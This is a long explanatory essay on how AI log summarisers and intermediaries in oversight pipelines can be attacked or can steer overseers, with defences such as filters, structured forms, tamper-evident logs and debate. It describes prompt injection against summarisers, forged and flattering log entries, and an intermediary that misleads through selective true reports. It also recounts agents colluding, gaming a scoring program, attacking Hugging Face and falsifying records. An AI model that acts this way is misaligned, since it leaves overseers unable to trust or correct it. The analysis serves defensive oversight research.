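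Email summaries are vulnerable in the same way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent messages. One email is a fake advertisement containing an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack succeeds, the user receives an ordinary-looking summary and has no reason to search for the missing message.

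### How often prompt injection succeeds

The email scenario was part of a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Each participant could write part of one email, file or web page that an AI agent would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer to the user did not reveal this. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

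The competition made attacks easier than usual. Participants could see the agent's conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for and could try again after a failure. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable.

Newer models do better on a benchmark that grew out of this work. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic estimates an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the figures are 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. If attempts were independent, Sol's figure would rise to about 38% after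 15 attempts. The measured 20.0% is lower, probably because successes cluster in certain scenarios.

Attacks through documents succeed much more often than attacks typed directly into a chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own success rates for attacks on Sol as about 0.05% for direct attacks and an average of 3.77% for attacks in content that an agent processes. A log summariser mainly has to withstand the second kind.

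Some models are much easier to manipulate than others. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, now publishes regular results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron and the Kimi models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A company that uses such a model to summarise millions of logs cheaply may be relying on one that is easy to manipulate.

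A model that resists a limited number of attacks may still fail against a persistent attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, share notes and make up to 320 attempts. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attackers succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 attempts. Weaker Gemini models succeeded in almost none within 150 attempts. A company that tests its summariser with a weak attacker could therefore wrongly conclude that the summariser is safe.

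Kurakin and colleagues made the test harder for the target by switching off the defences outside the model and giving the attackers harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement during a task about tutoring. A model that would refuse to steal a password may be less likely to refuse such a request. A summariser could likewise follow an instruction it reads to leave out one line.

These rates don't carry over directly to oversight pipelines, because the tests mostly measure whether an agent takes an action. A summariser without tools can't send money or delete files, and an outside attacker usually doesn't see the summary, which makes trial and error difficult. However, the agent under review writes much of its own log, so it would have many chances to influence the summariser. The agent and the summariser may also be the same model.

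### False entries and flattering accounts

An attacker can also give the summariser false facts instead of instructions. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested this in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* with documents such as chemical safety sheets and quality-control reports. They asked five models to turn source material into structured documents, and added malicious text either to the source or to the end of the prompt. A Claude Sonnet model never obeyed an instruction to abandon part of its task, and it left out information on request in only 5% of trials. But it accepted false information in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in all of them.

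Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept false information because correcting a fact is a normal part of this kind of work. The 45% figure may overstate the risk for log summaries, since half the trials put the malicious text in the prompt, where a model has more reason to trust it. The source documents were also synthetic.

A well-forged log entry is even harder for a model to detect, because it looks like any other entry. Falsified tool calls came to light in July 2026, so the danger is real. Suppose someone changes line 09:49 to "logged in as report user; read 18,000 rows of sales data". A faithful summariser will repeat this, and an overseer who checks the log will find the same false line. The overseer needs a second source, such as the database's own list of logins, to discover the forgery. Watson and colleagues likewise recommend comparing several sources before information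 enters a final document.

An agent can mislead the summariser without recording anything false, by describing its own actions favourably. It may call a risky step routine maintenance, for example, and the summariser may adopt that description. Evidence from scientific reviewing suggests that presentation influences models. In one study covered by *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, AI reviewers scored papers an average of 0.45 points higher after the papers were rewritten without changing their scientific content.

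An agent's final answer can also hide what the agent did. In the competition, when Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action, its final answer also met the judges' criteria, which included concealment, about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. The attackers were trying to cause this concealment, so these rates don't measure how often agents hide their actions on their own initiative. An overseer still shouldn't accept a final answer as proof of what happened. A summariser can help by separating the agent's claims from its logged actions, as in "The agent reported resolving an access problem; the log shows an administrator login."

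### Burying and scattering

A long record can hide a serious event even if everything in it is true. An agent that prints the full output of every command may produce 40,000 lines, only two of which show the event, without intending to hide them. Splitting the log into chunks makes the first summariser less likely to miss those two lines, but merging the chunk summaries can still drop them.

An attacker may also influence which items a summariser selects without giving it any instructions. In *Toward Trustworthy AI*, Lian, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied programs that summarise image collections by choosing representative images. Small changes to the similarity scores they used made the programs' selections less representative. The experiment did not involve language models or logs, but a pipeline that uses similarity scores to choose which logs to summarise could have the same weakness.

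When harm is scattered across records, no single record shows how they connect. Kurakin and colleagues mention the example of someone who lists the files in a directory, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step can be routine administration in its own session, but together they amount to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

Hierarchical summarisation can reveal such a pattern only if the first summaries keep details that look unimportant on their own and the related sessions end up in the same batch. For harm that a program can count, a running total is more reliable. In the sales example, at 60 customer rows a night, an alarm set at 1,000 rows per session would never go off, but an alarm for more than 1,000 rows in total would go off on the 17th night.

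### Separating instructions from data

The most direct defence against prompt injection is to make the model treat everything in a record as data. Developers train models to do this, and some products add a filter that looks for instructions in incoming text. Anthropic tested such filters on 40 coding scenarios, allowing the attacker 200 attempts at each. With the filters, the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 but rose from 8 to 11 for Claude Mythos 5, although the share of successful attempts on Mythos 5 fell slightly.

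Anthropic got better results in a web browser by combining the filters with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 then succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, down from 31.5%, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Only the filters would help a summariser, because it takes no actions that a classifier could block and would do harm through a misleading or missing sentence.

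Defences that work against known attacks may also fail when attackers adapt to them. Kurakin and colleagues describe earlier research in which adaptive attacks raised the success rate against twelve defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

For documents with hidden text, Lin recommends comparing the text that a program extracts from the file with the text visible in an image of the page, to catch instructions that human readers can't see. The comparison doesn't help with plain-text logs, where an instruction on line 20,000 is visible but nobody reads that far. A pipeline can also summarise each document in isolation before combining the results, so that an instruction in one document can't alter the summary of another.

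A filter should report suspicious text to the overseers as well as remove it, because an attempt to manipulate the summariser is itself a serious event. These filters do not protect against the other four kinds of misleading record, which may contain no instructions.

### Structured output

A pipeline can limit what a summariser can write by giving it a form to fill in. One field might record whether the agent used administrator rights, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers, and another might record the line number. A yes-or-no field can't carry an injected instruction to the next layer. The form also makes the summariser check for any administrator login, even if nothing in the log draws attention to it.

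However, a correctly completed form can still contain a wrong answer. The Claude model in Watson and colleagues' experiment accepted false information in 45% of trials, but broke the required format in only 1% of the trials designed to make it do so. The other models broke the format much more often. Across all five models, attacks on the format succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task, even though the format did not allow extra fields. The pipeline therefore needs an ordinary program that rejects any invalid form. Free-text fields remain a risk, because text from the record can pass through them to the aggregator.

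### Keeping the summariser's prompt secret

Sumers and colleagues withheld the exact prompt of Anthropic's summariser to reduce the risk of attacks. An attacker who has not seen the prompt will find it harder to tailor a record to the summariser's definitions of harm.

No one has directly measured how much this helps, but Kurakin and colleagues tested a related kind of secrecy, hiding the target model's reasoning from the attacker. When the attacker could read the reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 61% of scenarios. Hiding it raised that share to 73%. This is a useful gain, but attackers still succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

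Attacks often work on models other than the one they were designed for, which also limits the value of keeping the prompt secret. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in their benchmark and reran them on the other models, and between 44% and 81% of them succeeded on each model. Secrecy helps even less against an agent working inside the company, because the agent might have access to the files where the prompt is stored. It doesn't help against a forged log either, because the forger doesn't need to know what the summariser will look for.

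### Logs that the agent cannot alter

The best protection against forgery is to prevent the agent from writing or editing the log. The software that runs the agent's commands can write the log instead and send each entry to a separate system, where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

A *tamper-evident log* also lets an auditor detect later changes. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a code from the entry and the code before it:

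cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Here H is the hash function, and cᵢ is the code for entry i. If someone changes line 09:49, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Deleting the line or inserting another also breaks the chain.

A person or agent that can rewrite the whole file could also recalculate all the codes, so the logging software has to send the latest code regularly to a system that they can't access. If it does so every minute, an auditor who recalculates the chain can detect any change to entries more than a minute old. Restoring the original log requires a separate copy, because the chain only shows that the log was changed.

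None of this helps with events that were never logged, as when Anthropic's unmonitored agent deleted jobs on a computing cluster. A tamper-evident log also preserves false statements as reliably as true ones, so it will hold an authentic copy of an agent's misleading closing note and of any instruction to the summariser. The line "ran tests: 215 passed, 0 failed" may accurately record what the test program printed, even if the agent had weakened the tests beforehand. To rule that out, an overseer has to inspect the tests or rerun the original ones.

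## How a single intermediary can shape what overseers see

Even if a log is complete and unaltered, the overseer usually learns what it contains from a model that has read it. An *intermediary* is any summariser or aggregator between the records and the person who decides. If all the information passes through one intermediary, it can strongly influence the decision, even though it has no authority to approve or stop anything. Investigators can depend on an intermediary too, as METR did in 2026 when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst.

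### The gatekeeper argument

The argument that an intermediary has this kind of power rests on three premises:

1. The overseer cannot read the records.
2. The intermediary chooses what to report.
3. The overseer's decision depends on the report.

If all three are true, the intermediary can steer the decision, meaning that for at least some records it could write one report that would lead the overseer to approve the agent's work and another that would lead the overseer to stop it. In the example of the agent that sped up a sales report, a summary that opens with the administrator login would probably lead to an investigation, while one that mentions only the faster query and the 215 passed tests would not.

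The argument is about what the intermediary can do, so it applies to a well-behaved model as much as to a hostile one. It also applies to a model that has no goal, since even an unintended slant pushes many decisions in the same direction.

In practice, each premise is only partly true. Overseers can read some records, restrict what the intermediary writes and get information elsewhere. The better these measures work, the less power the intermediary keeps.

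### Reading some of the records

An overseer who can't read all 10,000 sessions can read a small random sample, but it will probably miss rare events. If ten of the sessions contain a serious event, the overseer would have to read about 26% of all 10,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Sampling works much better against frequent distortions. Suppose one in ten sessions the intermediary reports as harmless is actually harmful. An overseer who reads 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one harmful session, assuming they recognise it. Sampling therefore limits how often an intermediary can mislead the overseer undetected, but it can easily miss distortions of rare events.

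The overseer, or a program the intermediary can't influence, has to choose the sample. Drill-down doesn't meet this condition because the intermediary selects the links, so it limits invented claims much more than omissions.

### Fixing the form of the report

The second premise is weaker if the overseer decides in advance what the report must cover, as with a structured form. Requiring a citation for each answer makes a false "yes" easy to expose, but a false "no" is harder to catch because no single line of a log shows that something never happened.

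The wording of questions also affects how much the intermediary gets to decide. If asked "Did the agent take any significant risks?", it must judge what counts as significant, but it has almost no such choice when asked "How many files did the agent delete?" Asking for numbers also helps with probabilities. Experimental evidence suggests that people with an incentive to persuade are more likely to write "probable" than to give a percentage, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the same habit.

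A form can only cover events its designers anticipated, so it needs a free-text field for everything else, where the intermediary again chooses what to report. Many pipelines also reduce the completed form to a single label, such as "clear" or "needs review", which determines whether a person reads further. The intermediary can steer that decision through the label alone, however detailed the form is.

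### Other channels and sceptical readers

The overseer may also have information that does not come from the intermediary, such as customer complaints, bills from cloud providers and the login records that databases keep. These sources can remove most of the intermediary's power to hide harms that leave traces elsewhere. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the company will probably find out whatever the summary contains. It may not find out if an agent quietly weakens a security test, because nobody outside the company notices and the effect may appear only months later.

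An overseer who knows that the intermediary tends to play down problems can also treat a "minor issue" as a possible serious one. Overseers can correct for exaggeration or understatement in this way if it is consistent. But if the intermediary describes a harmless session and a harmful one identically, the overseer can't tell them apart from the reports, and can only trust both or distrust both.

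### Uncertainty absorption

Human organisations have long had the same problem. March and Simon (1993) call it *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. It occurs when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The next person up treats the inference as a fact and builds on it.

For example, an engineer may have 40 test results, three of them odd, and conclude that a part is probably sound. The engineer's manager hears that the part is sound and reports that the project is on schedule. The director can't question the engineer's judgement about the three odd results, because nothing in the manager's report shows that the schedule depends on it.

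Uncertainty absorption shifts influence to the person who draws the inference. March and Simon point out that the recipient can rarely judge whether the inference is correct and has to trust its source. The engineer in this example has no authority over the schedule but has largely determined what the director believes about it.

Some of this loss of detail is unavoidable, because a director who received all the evidence from every engineer would have no time to use it. The damage comes from losing information about how reliable a conclusion is, which happens easily. In experiments where participants passed on economic forecasts by voice message, they lost more than twice as much information about a forecast's reliability as about its level. Listeners who heard the retold versions then gave reliable and unreliable forecasts similar weight. The participants lost this information because reliability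 was less likely to come to mind as they spoke, not because they were trying to mislead anyone.

A language model with the whole log in its context window does not have to recall it in the same way, so this effect may differ in size. But the model still has to fit its summary into 300 tokens, and qualifications are easy to cut. To counter this, a pipeline can require the summariser to label each claim with its basis, such as "logged action", "agent's own statement" or "summariser's inference", and instruct the aggregator to keep the label.

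The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how serious the consequences can be. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers worried about the damage. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration "structural secrecy". Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* quotes the accident board's finding that managers' techniques "unknowingly imposed barriers" against engineering concerns and dissenting views.

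The board's report also reproduced a slide from an engineering briefing during the flight. The slide's heading suggested that the test data were reassuring. Near the bottom, the slide gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. A reader could have worked out from these figures that the test piece was 640 times smaller, but the slide's emphasis favoured the wrong conclusion.

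### AI systems as middle managers

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, proposed giving AI systems this intermediate role on purpose. Their report examines 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One of them, "interpretable hierarchical reporting", would arrange AI systems like the staff of a company, with some in "middle management" writing reports and passing on questions to people or to other AI systems.

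They compare the human overseer to the chief executive of a company with thousands of employees. She has neither the time nor the expertise to supervise everyone, so she meets a few managers, who summarise the company's activities at a level she can understand. The managers leave her a limited number of questions to decide and supply more detail when she asks. Each manager reviews other employees in a similar way.

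Layered reporting is attractive because the number of workers it can supervise grows exponentially with the number of layers. If everyone can follow ten reports, one layer covers 10 workers, two cover 100 and three cover 1,000. Critch and Krueger imagine AI systems carrying out huge numbers of business transactions that are profitable in the short term but may together cause pollution or exhaust resources. If oversight is expensive, companies and governments will be tempted to do without it. Cheap reports would reduce that temptation, and inspectors could examine records of the AI systems' messages to one another.

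In the three-layer example, the chief executive receives reports from ten managers, each covering 100 workers. If one manager is faulty, the chief executive may get a misleading picture of a tenth of the company. If a single aggregator merges the ten reports into one, a fault in that aggregator can affect everything she reads.

Two features of the proposal limit this power. The chief executive can question people further down the chain of command, so she can bypass a manager she doubts. Critch and Krueger also suggest involving people at more levels of the hierarchy, and in a related research direction they consider placing a human at every node. That would make it easier to hold somebody accountable but would be expensive. If each person had ten subordinates, supervising 1,000 AI workers would take 111 people in three layers. Most of them would still be reading reports from the layer below.

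As a first step towards such a system, they suggest letting AI agents learn which information to pass upwards, then using human feedback to make the reports readable. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to ensure that these reports reflect reality rather than "rationalizations", meaning plausible explanations that don't match what the system did. Training with human feedback could make this worse, since a reviewer who can't check the record may reward the more convincing report.

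Their other concerns are about the people involved. Overseers might not be vigilant enough about rare or unprecedented events, or might feel uncomfortable reporting them. A company might also involve too few people in order to work faster. Better reporting would then mainly make the AI systems more capable and improve safety only a little.

### Steering a reader who knows the rule

An intermediary can steer an overseer without deceiving them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can influence a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly how the sender chooses what to reveal.

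The main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to make the right decision and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further information she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result honestly.

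A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 of every 100 cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows the investigation works this way, but an incriminating result still means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

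The same reasoning applies to an overseer who has to approve or reject the work of AI agents. Suppose 80% of runs are safe, and the overseer approves a run only if they are at least 90% confident that it is safe. Without a report, they approve none. Now suppose an intermediary, for whatever reason, favours approval. It reports "clear" for every safe run and for 44% of the unsafe ones. For 1,000 runs, the result is:

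| | Reported as "clear" | Flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe runs | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Unsafe runs | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| All runs | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |

Of the 888 runs reported as clear, 800 (90.1%) are safe. This is above the overseer's threshold, so the overseer approves all 888, about 89% of the total. They know that roughly 88 of the approved runs are unsafe, but they don't know which ones.

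The intermediary can do this without lying. It could choose a check that every safe run passes and that 44% of unsafe runs also pass, perhaps because the check looks for deleted files but not for copied data. If "clear" means "passed the check", every "clear" report would be true and would pass a test of faithfulness.

There is a limit to how far the intermediary can go. Let *p* be the share of runs that are safe, *t* the confidence that the overseer requires, and *a* the share of runs that the overseer approves. At least a fraction *t* of the approved runs must be safe, so safe approved runs make up at least *a* × *t* of the total. This can't be more than *p*, the share of all runs that are safe. Therefore

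a ≤ p / t.

This gives 0.8 / 0.9, or 88.9%, for the overseer. For the prosecutor, with guilt in place of safety, it gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

### What the overseer loses

A 90% threshold makes sense if approving an unsafe run does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. If each safe approval gains 1 point, each unsafe approval loses 9. With honest reports on all 1,000 runs, the overseer could approve the 800 safe ones and gain 800 points. With the slanted reports, they gain 800 points and lose 792, for a net gain of 8. This is slightly better than having no report, so the overseer has a reason to keep using the intermediary, but it is only 1% of the benefit that the records could have provided.

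The overseer can recover much of the loss by committing to a stricter threshold. If they require 95% confidence and the intermediary adjusts its rule to get as many approvals as possible, only about 842 runs are approved, 42 of them unsafe, and the overseer's gain rises from 8 points to about 421. A 99% threshold would raise it to about 727. But with either threshold, the overseer has to reject a group of runs that is 93% safe, even though approving it would be worthwhile on its own. If the intermediary doesn't adjust, because its slant is an accident of training, the stricter threshold only blocks all the runs.

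The overseer's default decision also matters. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a sender can gain from persuasion only if there is some information it would want to share. If 95% of runs are safe and the approval threshold is 90%, an overseer without a report approves everything. An intermediary that favours approval then does best by revealing nothing useful, and all 50 unsafe runs in every 1,000 go through. Log review often works this way because agents carry on unless somebody intervenes, so an intermediary can let unsafe runs through simply by omitting the evidence.

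### A fixed and known rule

The calculation assumes that the intermediary's reporting rule is fixed and that the overseer knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption but give cases where it is a reasonable approximation, such as a school with a set grading policy or a clinical trial whose design researchers must register in advance.

A language model fits the first half of the assumption fairly well. The same model with the same instructions processes thousands of logs, and it can't choose to change its policy from day to day as a human manager can. Its behaviour may still vary with small differences between logs, and the developer may replace the model with a new version.

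The overseer is less likely to know the rule. They could estimate it by planting unsafe runs and counting how many the intermediary reports as clear, but the estimate would be imprecise even with 100 planted runs. If the intermediary clears 44 of them, the true rate is probably between about 34% and 54%. The estimate is also useless if the intermediary detects the planted runs and treats them differently.

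Without this assumption, the outcome depends on the overseer. Suppose the intermediary can write anything it likes and the overseer has no way to check. An overseer who understands that the intermediary favours approval will ignore the word "clear" and approve nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game than in theirs, so 89% is an upper limit when the overseer reasons correctly. An overseer who trusts that "clear" always means safe could exceed that limit by approving all 1,000 runs, including the 200 unsafe ones.

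Applying the model also requires a list of possible situations and their probabilities. An economist's LessWrong post, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, links the model to persuasive AI. One commenter doubts that anyone could define the possible world states in most practical cases. For a single decision, the two states "safe" and "unsafe" may be enough. The overseer still needs to know roughly what share of runs are unsafe, and their main source for that number may be the intermediary's earlier reports.

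### Rival reporters

One remedy is to add a second reporter with the opposite interest. Courts do this by hearing both the prosecution and the defence. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed the idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). In their model, the parties can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

A sophisticated decision-maker may be able to learn the truth from even one interested party. Suppose a car seller must tell the truth but may stay silent about the car's faults. A buyer who understands the seller's motives will take silence about the brakes as a sign that they are bad. Every seller except the one with the worst brakes therefore has a reason to say how good theirs are. But this works only if the buyer knows which questions to ask. An overseer who has never thought of the administrator password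 won't notice that a summary omits it.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally solve the problem for a less informed decision-maker, but can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. One party then has a reason to disclose whatever another would like to hide. The decision-maker must be able to check the disclosures but doesn't have to think of every question.

In the example with 1,000 runs, a company could add a second model that it rewards for finding unsafe runs among the 888 reported as clear. If the second model finds each of the 88 unsafe runs with a probability of 0.8 and cites lines in the log that prove it, about 18 remain, and the share of safe runs among those approved rises from 90% to almost 98%. If the second model misses the same kinds of unsafe runs as the first, it may find none of the 88, however strongly the company rewards it.

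Gentzkow and Kamenica returned to the question in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), using their own model, in which senders choose what information to produce. They found that competition can either increase or reduce the information the decision-maker receives. Competing senders are guaranteed to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded only if each one can, on its own, add enough to what the others reveal to reach any more informative outcome.

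In an oversight pipeline, a rival therefore needs access to the raw records. A second model that reads only the first one's summaries can't reveal what they leave out. If both reporters have full access and opposite interests, the slanted rule in the example is no longer stable. The second reporter gains by identifying any unsafe runs that were approved, and the first gains by showing that any safe runs that were rejected are safe. In theory, this continues until the overseer knows which runs are safe.

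Two reporters that both favour approval don't have this effect, because neither gains by exposing the 88 unsafe runs. Adding a second model from another company is therefore not enough if both companies train their models to produce reassuring reports.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to act as rivals of this kind. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which model wins. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so a judge can reach the right answer to a question they couldn't have answered alone.

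In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters can read. The judges were in a similar position to an overseer who can't read the log. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared in it. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate and 60% accurate without any help. For weaker language models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

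Debate seems to depend on this difference in access to information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. When the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if they couldn't see the text the debaters could read, but the results were mixed on tasks where judges and debaters had the same information.

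A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, supports debate with some reservations. People judged factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19, and were 4% to 10% more accurate with two opposing AI advisers than with one. Those who started out sceptical of mainstream views also improved, but by less than the others.

Debate may protect less well against a much stronger model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, and compared the models' strength using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With a gap of 400 Elo points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three. Even the debate result is too low for a company to rely on as a safeguard.

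A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a new form of debate to prevent this, and prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof depends on assumptions about the arguments that may not hold for every question.

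For reviewing logs, debate has one clear advantage over checking citations. A citation check starts from what the summary contains, but an opponent with access to the log can point out that the summary omits lines 09:48 and 09:49. The judge then has to read only those two lines to see that the objection is correct. However, most of these experiments gave the judge a specific question with a known answer, while an overseer often doesn't know what to ask. A company could give the debaters a standing question, such as "Did this agent do anything its user did not authorise?", and use debate for a random sample of runs as well as for those that another monitor has flagged. If it used only flagged runs, that monitor would become the gatekeeper, because any run it missed would never be debated.

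## An investigation that relied on AI analysts

Between late July and mid-August 2026, three researchers investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July. The records were far too long for them to read, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found and how far they trust it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and took part as a METR contractor.

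### The incident and the terms of the investigation

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to trick the program that scored the test. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

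About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, covering 26 June to 13 July. The causes of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that no removal affected their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 for each transcript.

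### Ten thousand novels in six days

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. Semafor puts their combined length at roughly 10,000 typical novels. At ten hours a novel, one person would need 100,000 hours to read them, or about 50 working years. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

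Models could get through the text much faster. If a typical novel is 130,000 tokens long, 10,000 novels come to 1.3 billion tokens. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough in principle to run through the whole collection in under four minutes. The difficulty was turning the collection into something three people could read and check.

They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents as analysts for this, and these agents often managed nested trees of sub-agents. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn them. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol went through the transcripts one context window at a time, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analyst then read the top-rated entries and a random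 selection of the others, examined some transcripts more closely, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable examples.

The investigators read these write-ups and checked selected passages against the transcripts. They also read some passages chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out, but an analyst had picked most of the passages they saw.

Even when condensed, the analysts' output ran to well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the final visit for three of the twelve searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that he semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", a slang word for low-quality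 AI output.

### The missing transcripts

One of the most serious gaps was in the records. OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out many agents that had taken part in other ways.

The investigators estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by checking them against the message board. They took a random sample of 100 messages and had an analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst identified the agent behind only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

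OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board's address. The new transcripts changed the investigators' understanding considerably. According to Greenblatt, they did not learn until this visit that agents had falsified some of the records, that one agent had directed much of the cheating research, or how the agents had divided up their work. They reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the final day.

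The earlier transcripts didn't contain the evidence for most of this, so a better analyst could not have found it there. The check exposed the gap because the message board was a separate record of the same events.

### Errors in the analysis

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution about the analysts' work. One is ordinary error. While making an early version of a figure, an analyst missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another analyst reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

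The missing data was probably the harder error to spot, because a chart drawn from incomplete data may look normal. The investigators expect that the analysis contains other errors they haven't caught.

Some results also depended heavily on how an analyst interpreted its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring. A classifier also could not reliably distinguish messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scoring program, so the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

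Better instructions helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. They did not measure this, because the human version would have taken 50 working years. Greenblatt notes that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, and that each could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once. Despite these limits, the analysts' explanations were often overconfident.

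### A charitable reading

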